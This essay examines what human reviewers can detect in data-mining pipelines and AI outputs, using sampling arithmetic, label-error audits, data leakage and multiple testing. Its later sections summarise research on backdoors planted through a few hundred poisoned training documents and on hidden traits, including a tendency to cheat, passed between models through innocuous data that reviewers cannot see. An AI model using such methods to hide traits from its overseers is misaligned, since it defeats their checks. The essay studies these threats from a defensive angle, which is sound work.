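# Human review of data mining and AI outputs: what a reviewer can detect

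## What a data-mining pipeline is and why human review of it is doubted

Data mining uses algorithms to find patterns in large collections of records. Tax and benefits offices use it to pick out suspicious claims, banks to spot unusual payments, and armed forces to propose targets. The patterns are sometimes wrong, or right in general but wrong about a particular person, so laws and company policies often require someone to check the output before anyone acts on it. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's automated system is likely to have a high impact. A Washington State law allows agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) includes both rules in its survey of 41 policies from around the world.

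Critics argue that human review catches little, because nobody can examine everything that went into the result. How far they are right depends on what the reviewer is checking, which depends on how the result is produced.

### From records to flags

A data-mining pipeline is the full sequence of collecting records, cleaning them, joining them, finding patterns or fitting a model, scoring, and delivering an output that someone acts on. Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, used "data mining" only for the step in which an algorithm searches for patterns. This is the seventh of nine steps in their process, which starts with understanding the field and choosing a goal and ends with using the findings. They noted that most earlier research had concentrated on the algorithm, although the other steps also matter to success.

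A hypothetical benefits office wants to find fraudulent claims. It joins three databases, fits a model to past fraud cases, scores 100,000 current claims and flags 2,000 of them.

| Stage | What happens in the office | What a reviewer could look at |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | The office takes its own claims register, payroll records from the tax authority and a register of addresses | What each field means, how old the entries are, which people are missing |
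| Cleaning | A program removes duplicates, standardises names and dates, and fills or drops empty fields | The program's rules; a sample of records before and after |
| Joining | A program links entries whose names and birth dates match closely enough | The matching rule; a sample of linked entries |
| Fitting a model | An algorithm computes which combinations of fields went with fraud in past cases | Where the past cases came from, which fields the model uses, how it performs on past cases kept out of the fitting |
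| Scoring | The model assigns each of the 100,000 claims a number for its resemblance to past fraud | The spread of the scores; how a score moves when one field changes |
| Flagging | The office sends the 2,000 highest-scoring claims to its staff | The reason for the cut-off; the file behind each flag |

An output is what the system produces, in this case a score and sometimes a flag that marks a person or record for further attention. The reviewer is the person who checks an output, or the process that produced it, before or after the output takes effect.

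The table makes the work look more orderly than it is. Fayyad and colleagues describe a process with many human decisions and possible loops between any two steps. For example, an analyst who dislikes the first model may go back, clean the data differently and try again. Someone who sees only the final version does not see the discarded ones. The discarded versions matter because a long enough search through enough fields will turn up meaningless patterns. Statisticians criticise this kind of searching as "data dredging".

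Australia's Robodebt scheme was a real system much like this one. Between 2016 and 2019 it matched tax-office income data against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices without adequate human oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes the scheme as one of its cases. The paper is from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

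### Three tasks under one name

Suppose one of the 2,000 flags is wrong because the joining program assigned a claimant the wages of someone else with the same name. "Human review" of that flag could mean any of three tasks.

- **Examining the pipeline** (how was this made?). The reviewer reads the matching rule and finds that it links any two people who share a name and a year of birth.
- **Validating an output** (is this one right?). The reviewer telephones the employer and learns that the claimant never worked there.
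- **Auditing performance** (how often is it right?). The reviewer has investigators work through 200 flags drawn at random and counts the mistakes.

A reviewer can do one of these well without accomplishing the others. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, describe an extreme case, an algorithm that flips a coin to choose between two answers. Its user can understand the process completely and still have no idea whether a given answer is correct. Conversely, the call to the employer settles one flag but reveals nothing about the matching rule and does not settle the other 1,999. An audit can find that one flag in five is wrong without identifying which ones. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also argue that users who get feedback may learn how reliable a system is overall, but that this offers little help in deciding whether it is correct in a particular case.

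The tasks also require different people and different information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for accuracy to decline gradually over many cases and eventually retraining the model. It also includes a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Some faults are visible only across many cases. If the benefits model flags people from one district far more often than their conduct warrants, an investigator who opens one file at a time may find nothing odd in any of them.

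Policy writers usually use "human oversight" to mean validation. Green defines oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision, and the EDPS paper likewise focuses on the period before an output takes effect, when an operator can still intervene.

### How to score a reviewer

One can measure how well a reviewer validates outputs if the truth about each output is known. Suppose the benefits office has a reviewer look at all 2,000 flags, and later investigates each one thoroughly enough to establish which were wrong. The results, with invented numbers, fall into four cells.

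| | Reviewer rejects the flag | Reviewer accepts the flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag is wrong** | 240 (error caught) | 160 (error missed) | 400 |
| **Flag is correct** | 80 (false alarm) | 1,520 (correct flag kept) | 1,600 |
| **Total** | 320 | 1,680 | 2,000 |

Three rates come out of the table:

- The **error base rate** is the share of all outputs that are wrong before review: 400 of 2,000, or 20%.
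- The **detection rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches: 240 of 400, or 60%.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects: 80 of 1,600, or 5%.

A "false alarm" here is a mistake by the reviewer. Fraud investigators often use the same term when the model mistakenly flags an honest claimant, which is a wrong output in this table.

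This reviewer reduces the share of wrong flags from 20% to about 9.5%, since 160 of the 1,680 flags that pass review are wrong. The detection rate alone would not show this improvement, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore treats review as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Signal detection separates sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, a general readiness to reject or accept.

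The number of rejections is also a poor guide to the quality of review. A second reviewer who never opened a file and rejected 16% of the flags at random would also reject 320 on average, but only 64 of those would be errors and 256 would be correct flags. A manager who only counted rejections could not tell the two reviewers apart. Yet Green found several guidance documents that treat frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human's role in the decision is nominal.

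The table covers only the 2,000 claims that the model flagged. Any fraud among the other 98,000 is also an error, but the reviewer never sees it.

### What the critics say

The bluntest statements on both sides concern military AI. In Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of the US campaign in Iran, gives the usual official assurance: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also credits AI tools with cutting work that once took hours or days down to seconds. Critics worry about that speed. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, they warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

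A year earlier, Heidy Khlaaf had based the objection on the volume of data. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and previously led safety audits of AI-powered systems. MIT Technology Review quoted her in *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025), a 15 April article on the US military's use of chatbot-style AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. "'Human in the loop' is not always a meaningful mitigation," she said. In her view, when a model draws on thousands of data points, a person could not realistically sift through them to determine whether the output was wrong. Her claim covers only one way of validating an output, which is going back to the data behind it. Her "not always" also leaves room for cases in which a human check works.

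Green's claim is broader. Of his 41 policies, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". The survey shows what governments expect of people. To assess whether people can meet those expectations, Green relies on other researchers' experiments and field studies. He concludes that the vast majority of this research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions in the policies. Some of the evidence shows people trusting a system too much, as when police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. But he also cites American judges who regularly depart from the advice of risk-assessment algorithms and typically make matters worse by doing so. In terms of the four-cell table, Green's complaint is about both low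 detection rates and high false-alarm rates. He notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who used a child-welfare screening tool managed to override many of its errors.

Green worries most that human review creates a false sense of security. People accept a flawed algorithm because a human oversees it, and when it fails, they blame that person instead of the officials who chose the algorithm. He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm, and show evidence for any human check on it, before the public approves its use. The EDPS paper likewise warns that relying on operators to catch a system's errors "assumes that system defects will be obvious", whereas flawed algorithms often produce subtle problems that even trained users miss.

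### The argument in four premises

None of these critics sets out the whole argument step by step. Put together from their statements and from the older research behind them, it runs as follows:

1. The data are too many for a person to read.
2. Nobody can follow the route from the data to the output.
3. Without an independent check, a reviewer can judge only how an output looks.
4. A reviewer's attention and independence weaken over many outputs that are mostly correct.

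Therefore reviewers catch only obvious failures.

In the benefits office, Khlaaf's premise about the volume of data applies to more than the flagged claimant's file. The claimant's score depends on what the algorithm computed from all the past fraud cases, so a reviewer who wanted to trace a flag back to its data would have to read those cases too.

The next premise concerns opacity, an observer's inability to tell how a system got from its inputs to its output. Opacity differs from volume, because the length of a calculation does not determine how easy it is to follow. The EDPS paper quotes at length a 1983 paper on industrial automation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She observed that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor it. The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following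 its rules correctly, and can judge only whether its decisions seem "acceptable". Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Green extends the point to prediction, arguing that it is harder to judge the quality of an algorithm's prediction than to make a prediction oneself.

An independent check is a way to find the right answer without using the system under review, such as the telephone call to the employer. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call users "epistemically dependent" on a system when they have difficulty verifying its outputs independently. This can happen even when users could check the outputs in principle. Recruiters using HireVue, a hiring system that scores recorded job interviews, could watch the recordings themselves, but under time pressure they rely on the score.

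A reviewer who cannot check an output independently can only judge whether it is plausible. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported, at its highest level of certainty, that the United States had launched five missiles. Ground radar could not yet confirm or refute the report. After five minutes, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was probably a false alarm, partly because he distrusted the system and partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. He was right; sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp present this as the ideal case of a human correcting a machine, but Petrov could judge only that the report looked wrong. If the same fault had shown several hundred missiles, his distrust of the system would have been his only remaining reason for doubt.

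The last premise is psychological. In the invented office, four out of five flags are correct, so most careful checks end in agreement, and a reviewer may become less attentive and check less. Even an attentive reviewer can lose independence through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgement.

The volume of data prevents a reviewer from reading all the inputs, and the opacity of the model prevents the reviewer from retracing its steps. If no independent check is available either, the reviewer has only the output to go on and can catch only obvious errors, meaning those a competent reviewer can recognise without looking anything up or redoing the work. Deference and fading attention lower the detection rate even for these. If these premises hold, reviewers should have a fair detection rate for obvious errors and a rate near zero for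 the rest. This prediction applies to examining the pipeline and validating outputs, but not to auditing performance, because an office can estimate how often its flags are wrong from a well-investigated sample without reading all the data or understanding the model.

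## How much of a large dataset a person can check

People can read every record in some large datasets. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the benefits office's 100,000 claims would need about 8,300 hours, or a little over four years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Ten reviewers could finish in five months, which would be expensive but feasible for an office.

Nobody could read all the text that developers use to train a large language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 13 million hours, or 6,500 working years, to read them all.

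An observed checking speed gives an estimate of the same order of magnitude for another collection. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, had volunteers check samples from five public text collections. A native English speaker checked 100 well-formed English sentences in just under two minutes. One of the collections, mC4, has 8.5 billion sentences in the languages they examined. At two minutes per hundred, checking them all would take about 1,400 working years. Neither estimate includes time to look anything up.

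The largest collections are too big for a person to read in full, but a reviewer who only wants to know whether a collection is sound can read a random sample.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose that a share p of the records has some defect, and that a reviewer reads n records drawn at random. The chance that any one record is free of the defect is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one defective record, n must be large enough to bring this down to 5%:

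(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p.

| Share of records with the defect | Records to read for a 95% chance of meeting one | Time at one minute per record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Half an hour |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 25 working years |

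The formula does not include the size of the collection. A sample of 299 will probably turn up a defect that affects 1% of records, and it is as likely to do so in a billion web pages as in 100,000 claims. A reviewer who reads 300 records and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the defect affects no more than about 1% of the collection. The benefits office could use the same method to sample the claims that its model did not flag.

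The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every defect they see. If the reviewer detects only 60% of them, as in the invented office, the share of records in which they will notice a defect falls from p to 0.6p. Finding a defect that affects 1% of records then requires checking 498 records instead of 299.

Kreutzer and colleagues showed that reading a small sample can reveal major faults in a large dataset. They checked five collections of text, which came mostly from automatic crawls of the web and had been sorted by language with software. For each of 205 single-language portions, a volunteer read a random sample of 100 lines, or all of them if there were fewer. In 87 portions, less than half of the text was usable. In 15, the volunteers found no usable text. Much of the text labelled as Hawaiian in mC4, one of the five collections, was Twi, a language of Ghana. The 51 volunteers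 read about 21,000 lines in total and covered at most about 0.002% of the sentences in any collection.

Reviewers did not always need to know the language. In CCAligned, a collection of sentences paired with their supposed translations, people without proficiency agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a pair was correct. Most of the problems reviewers found had gone unreported, although anyone who looked at 100 lines could have found them. Developers had usually judged such collections by how well systems trained on them performed, and they mostly tested those systems in widely used languages.

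A reviewer who drew a single random sample from all of mC4 would have missed the problem too. More than 63% of its sentences are in one of eight major languages, and nearly all of those sentences are correct. Kreutzer and colleagues found that 93% of the text was correct when they weighted each language by its number of sentences, but only 72% when they weighted all languages equally. To check the small parts of a collection, a reviewer has to sample each of them separately. In the benefits office, that would mean a separate sample from each of the three databases, and perhaps from each district.

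Some of the errors were harder to see. WikiMatrix is a collection of sentence pairs that software extracted from Wikipedia, and on average two-thirds of the sampled pairs in each language were not translations of each other. One pair matched an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both sentences are fluent and similar in form, so a reviewer who doesn't compare their meanings will miss the mismatch, and skimming more pairs won't help.

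### Machine search with human confirmation

Checking a sample shows that a dataset has errors, but nearly all of them remain. Someone has to find each error to correct it, and software can narrow the search.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten datasets used to test models. ImageNet, for example, has 50,000 test photographs, each labelled with what it shows. The researchers had a model predict labels for photographs it had not trained on. Their software used the disagreements between predictions and labels to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many photographs, starting with those where the model most strongly favoured a different label. Five paid workers looked at each flagged photograph. If fewer than three of them agreed with the existing label, the researchers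 counted it as an error.

The software flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and the workers confirmed 2,916 label errors, almost 6% of the whole set. A random sample of 50 photographs would very probably have revealed that ImageNet had wrong labels, but finding all 2,916 without the software would have required checking all 50,000 photographs, about nine times as many as the workers saw.

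The human step was just as necessary, because letting the software change labels unchecked would often have replaced a right label with a wrong one. On average, the workers confirmed only 51% of the flags across the ten datasets. They confirmed 275 of 307 in AudioSet, a collection of sound clips, but only 15 of 100 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The estimate that an average of 3.3% of labels were wrong is a minimum, since nobody checked the examples that the software had not flagged.

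When the software flagged too many items for people to check, the researchers had workers check a random sample. In QuickDraw, which has 50 million drawings, the software flagged 6.8 million as possibly mislabeled. Workers checked 2,500 of these and confirmed that 1,870 were mislabeled, so the researchers estimated that about 5.1 million drawings had wrong labels.

Wrong labels in a test set also undermine performance audits, because the auditor treats the labels as the truth. Correcting the known errors in ImageNet did not change which models ranked highest. But Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of mislabelled photographs were 6% higher, the smaller of two well-known models would be more accurate on the corrected labels. An auditor using the uncorrected labels would then choose the larger model by mistake.

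Software is not always a good first filter. Kreutzer and colleagues tried to clean the worst parts of CCAligned with a program that identifies languages. In the median case, the program raised the share of correct pairs from 14% to 44%, but recall, the share of good pairs that the filter keeps, fell by 77.5%. For languages with little text to begin with, the filter may leave too little to use.

### Defects too rare to sample

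The sample size in the last row of the table is discouragingly large, and some defects that rare matter. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and other institutions, studied "poisoning", in which someone plants documents in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and varied the number of planted documents in each one's training data.

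In one experiment, about 250 planted documents were enough to give language models of every size tested a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase is present. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. The phrase made the models produce nonsense, but they otherwise behaved normally, so an ordinary test of their outputs could easily miss the fault.

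One hundred documents were not enough to create the backdoor, and the researchers did not train models larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German.

If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest training set held about 260 million documents, of which 250 were planted. By the formula, a reviewer would need a sample of 3.1 million documents for a 95% chance of including at least one planted document. Reading the sample at one minute per document would take 26 working years, assuming the reviewer would recognise a planted document.

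Unlike Kreutzer's case, this one favours the attacker because the number of defective records is fixed, so the sample a reviewer needs grows with the collection. If a defect affected a fixed share of the records, the necessary sample would stay the same size however large the collection became. To find one of 250 planted documents, a reviewer has to read about 1.2% of the collection. In a collection ten times as large, that would mean reading 31 million documents, which would take 260 working years.

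Finding one planted document would also leave the rest in place. A reader who went through 1.2% of the collection would find about three of the 250 on average. To leave only 100, which was too few to work in these experiments, the reader would have to find and remove 150. That would mean reading about 60% of the collection, which would take about 1,300 years.

The same reasoning supports Khlaaf's point about military targeting. Suppose a model draws on 5,000 data points to propose a target, and one of them is wrong. A reviewer who doesn't know which one would have to check 4,750 of them for a 95% chance of finding it, which would take about two working weeks at a minute each. A reviewer who knows where to look has much less to check. In the benefits office, someone who suspects that a claimant's wages were recorded wrongly can open that one entry and ignore the past fraud cases.

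### Searching for what is already known

Software can find very rare records if someone can specify what to look for. LAION-5B is a public collection of 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. His audit relied largely on hashes, short codes that software computes from images to identify them. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known illegal images, so a program can check a collection against them. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the audit found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside parties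 validated 1,008 of them.

Thiel's team could not check the images by eye because most US institutions, including theirs, may not legally view such images even to verify them, as a report in the AI Incident Database explains.

LAION, the non-profit organisation that built the collection, withdrew it and ran a second search, comparing its links and image hashes with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and a further list from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 links that the Stanford study had validated, and removed them without anyone opening an image. The matches made up 0.000038% of the collection. By the formula above, a person would have to look at about 7.8 million images to have a 95% chance of finding one.

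The matches came from a list that people had compiled over many years, so the search could find only images on that list. LAION had filtered the collection for illegal material before first releasing it, but the filters missed these links. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by the time of the search. That bound applies only to images the organisations already knew about, since this kind of matching cannot count illegal images that nobody has reported.

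Thiel went somewhat further by having software look for images that resembled known ones, which produced many new candidates that outside parties then verified. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, raised a separate problem when it gave LAION 399 links to photographs that might reveal private information about children. These photographs were legal, so a list of illegal images would not have led anyone to them. LAION could confirm the concern for only some of the 399, but removed all the links that matched.

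### Defects that no single record shows

Research on "subliminal learning" suggests that a person can't always see that something is wrong with a record, even after opening the right one. In every case so far, they could in principle have seen the problem.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another copy of itself through data that does not refer to the trait. *Nature* published their study in 2026. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the central experiment. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a second copy of the model, the "student", on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher with a general tendency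 towards harmful behaviour also passed this tendency to its student through lists of numbers, and a reviewer who read every list would have found nothing else in them.

Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. Their teacher, instructed to love a particular animal, paraphrased statements on unrelated subjects, such as software updates. One language model discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a second checked the rest and rejected about 2% of them. Students trained on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was weaker for other animals, at 11 points for eagles and under 3 for elephants and wolves, and was not statistically significant for owls. The researchers did not have people check the paraphrases, so they could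 not fully rule out slight differences in meaning that a careful reader might notice.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to a common training shortcut called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In the paper's experiments, the effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the student model receiving the same background instructions in testing as in training. One model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched, but in 13% when the researchers left them out.

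Nief and colleagues worked with models whose parameters are public. Gisler and colleagues used a model from OpenAI, which does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the LoRA explanation applies to their results. There is more agreement that the teacher and student usually have to be closely related. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found weaker transfer between different models. Traits other than favourite animals can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on tasks, though again only under particular conditions.

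Software that examines the records has had mixed success. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested programs that estimate how much each training record contributed to a given behaviour. With one model, the best program ranked the records well when the hidden preference was for dogs, and less well when it was for elephants. With another model, ranking whole records barely worked for most animals. The researchers also had to tell the programs which behaviour to trace, so this method would not reveal a trait that nobody suspected.

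Examining the trained model has worked better. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had one teacher produce datasets for several tasks and trained a fresh copy of the student on each. Each task changed the student's parameters differently, but the hidden trait changed them in much the same way every time. The researchers isolated this common change and exaggerated it in the student, which then began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects. They did not have to know the trait beforehand, but a person still had to read and interpret the answers. The method also requires several datasets from the same teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a technique that needs only one trained model and identified the trait in nearly every student.

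The premise about volume is therefore only partly true. Nobody can read a very large collection, but a reviewer who spends a few hours on a random sample from each part that matters will usually find a visible defect that affects one record in a hundred. A defect in one record in a million is too rare for a person to find by reading, so finding it requires software that can be told what to look for. The size of the collection makes no difference for a trait that no record shows, because a reviewer would miss it even with 6,500 years to spend on the data. Even a reviewer who established that every record was correct would have checked only the pipeline's input, before any program had cleaned, joined or scored it.

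## Errors in the processing steps and the opacity of the model

People write the programs that clean and join records, so other people can read the code. In the benefits office, the rule that links a claim to a payroll entry might be ten lines long, and a reviewer could follow it without knowing any statistics. But most reviewers don't have the code. The investigator who receives a flag gets only a name, a score and perhaps a file, and some processing errors leave all of these looking normal.

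### Two people in one record

The office's joining program links entries that share a name and a year of birth. In this invented case, both registers are correct.

| | Name | Date of birth | Town | Earnings last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims register** | Maria Lopez | 14 March 1984 | Northfield | 0 (as she reported) |
| **Payroll records** | Maria Lopez | 2 November 1984 | Southport | 31,400 |
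| **Joined record** | Maria Lopez | 1984 | Northfield | 0 reported, 31,400 paid |

The joined record looks just like that of a claimant who hid a job. The model gives it a high score, as it should for such a record, and the investigator sees a good reason for the flag. The second town and the full dates of birth would have exposed the mistake, but the program dropped them. Anyone who compares the two original entries will see the mistake at once.

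A reviewer who reads the rule can also estimate how often this could happen. If 200 people in the records share a name, they form 19,900 pairs. If their birth years fall at random across 50 years, about 398 of those pairs will also share a birth year. A rule that required the full date of birth would leave about one such pair. The office could rerun the join from the original registers with the stricter rule and list every claimant whose wages changed. This would correct all the affected flags together.

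Records can also merge when the matching rule is sound. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026) used several public collections of EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity taken from the scalp. One collection covered 70 people with long identity numbers. When someone exported the table of measurements, the software rounded those numbers, and only 39 distinct ones remained. The identity number and measurements in each row still looked plausible. Counting the distinct people before and after the export would have revealed the fault. Ugail and colleagues could not rule out further mix-ups without checking the original recordings, so they treated their results from this collection as provisional.

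### The same patients in training and test data

Before using a model, developers usually test it on past cases that they did not use to fit it. Leakage is the presence of information in the training or test data that will not be available when the model is in use, and it makes the model look better than it is. The individual outputs look normal, and the error is in the test results used as evidence that the model works.

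*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) measured how large the effect can be. The researchers used five-minute EEG recordings from 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease and 49 people who complained of memory problems but showed no measurable impairment. They cut each recording into two-second segments, about 150 per person. They then trained a model from an earlier study to tell the two groups apart, and tested it in two ways.

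In one version, the researchers shuffled the segments together and held back a tenth for testing, as many published studies do. On average, 135 of a person's segments went into training and 15 into the test. Segments from one person resemble each other, so a model can learn to recognise the person and repeat the diagnosis from the training data. The model classified 99.8% of the test segments correctly. In the other version, they kept all of a person's segments on the same side of the split, so the model was tested only on people who were not in the training data. Its accuracy fell to 53.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

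The effect was smaller when the task was to find epileptic seizures within a recording. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1% with new patients. Each patient had segments with and without seizures, so recognising the patient was not enough to tell which segments contained one.

Leakage can also exaggerate the performance of a model that has learned something real. Ugail and colleagues trained a model to distinguish 33 people with depression from 30 healthy people. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. The AUC was 0.9996 when they tested the model on shuffled segments and 0.939 when they tested it on new people. The faulty test with shuffled segments also gave far more consistent results when they repeated it, and a reviewer could easily mistake that consistency for a sign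 of quality.

A reviewer can find this kind of leakage by reading the code that splits the data, or by testing the model on new patients. The published description is often not enough. Brookshire and colleagues examined 63 studies that used similar models to identify disorders from EEG, and only 17 clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split. In four studies, they could not tell how the researchers had split the data. Even a split by person may still leak information, because relatives have similar brains. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* recommends keeping whole families together.

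The problem extends beyond brain recordings. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found errors in machine-learning research. They found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They consider this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of legal research found such problems in 156 of 171 papers. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so these figures do not measure the overall rate of leakage in science.

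Kapoor and Narayanan also checked research on predicting civil wars themselves. Several papers had claimed that complex models were much better at this than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted factors to estimate a probability. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that predicted civil war and had both tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. They found leakage in four of the 12, and only those four claimed that complex models performed better. All four had appeared in leading journals.

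In one of these papers, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so each set contained information from the other. Two more papers wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values. The fourth included fields that were stand-ins for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the other their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

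According to the Princeton page, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. Journal reviewers often don't see the code or data, and those who do rarely have time to rerun the analysis. The errors can therefore go unnoticed for years. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone discovered leakage in it.

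Some leakage is easier to see. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. A doctor who read the list of fields would object immediately, even without knowing any machine learning. To reveal leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about how they split their data, why each field is legitimate and whether the test cases represent the people the claim is about. They found that the answers would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers. But a researcher can answer wrongly, and a reviewer cannot verify the answers without the code and data.

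### Findings from a long search

Leakage gives a false picture of how well a model performs. Repeated testing can produce a pattern that does not exist at all.

Analysts commonly accept a pattern at the "5% level", which means that if there were no real effect, chance would produce a pattern at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. This is a reasonable safeguard for a single test, but an analyst in the benefits office might test 1,000 combinations of district, filing day and household type for a link to fraud. Even if none is really linked to fraud, about 50 will pass by chance.

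One of the 50 might be that tenants in the northern districts who file on Thursdays commit more fraud. The numbers behind it would be correct, and someone could probably think of an explanation. A stricter significance threshold would not help much, since about ten of the 50 would also pass at the 1% level and one at the 0.1% level. A reviewer who sees only the result that passes at the 0.1% level cannot tell whether the analyst tried one pattern or 1,000.

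Even if 20 of the 1,000 patterns are real and the test detects 80% of those, the analyst will have 16 true findings and about 49 false ones. About three-quarters of the findings will be false, and the analyst cannot tell from an individual finding whether it is one of them.

A reviewer could detect the problem from a log of the discarded tests. Knowing there were 1,000 tests, the reviewer can require each pattern to pass at a thousandth of the usual level, or 0.005%. This leaves at most a 5% chance of one or more false findings, but it will also reject some real patterns. If there is no log, the office can test the findings on claims that were not used in the search. About two or three of the 50 false findings would pass this second test by chance, and probably none would pass a third test on another new set of claims.

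Analysts can have much the same effect on a result without running many tests, because each chooses one of several equally defensible ways to analyse the data. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams of researchers the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds. The teams adjusted their estimates for 21 different combinations of other factors.

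A reader given only one of the 29 analyses would not know how much its result depended on that team's choices. A record of those choices would help, but the reader would also have to rerun the analysis with different choices to see whether the result changed.

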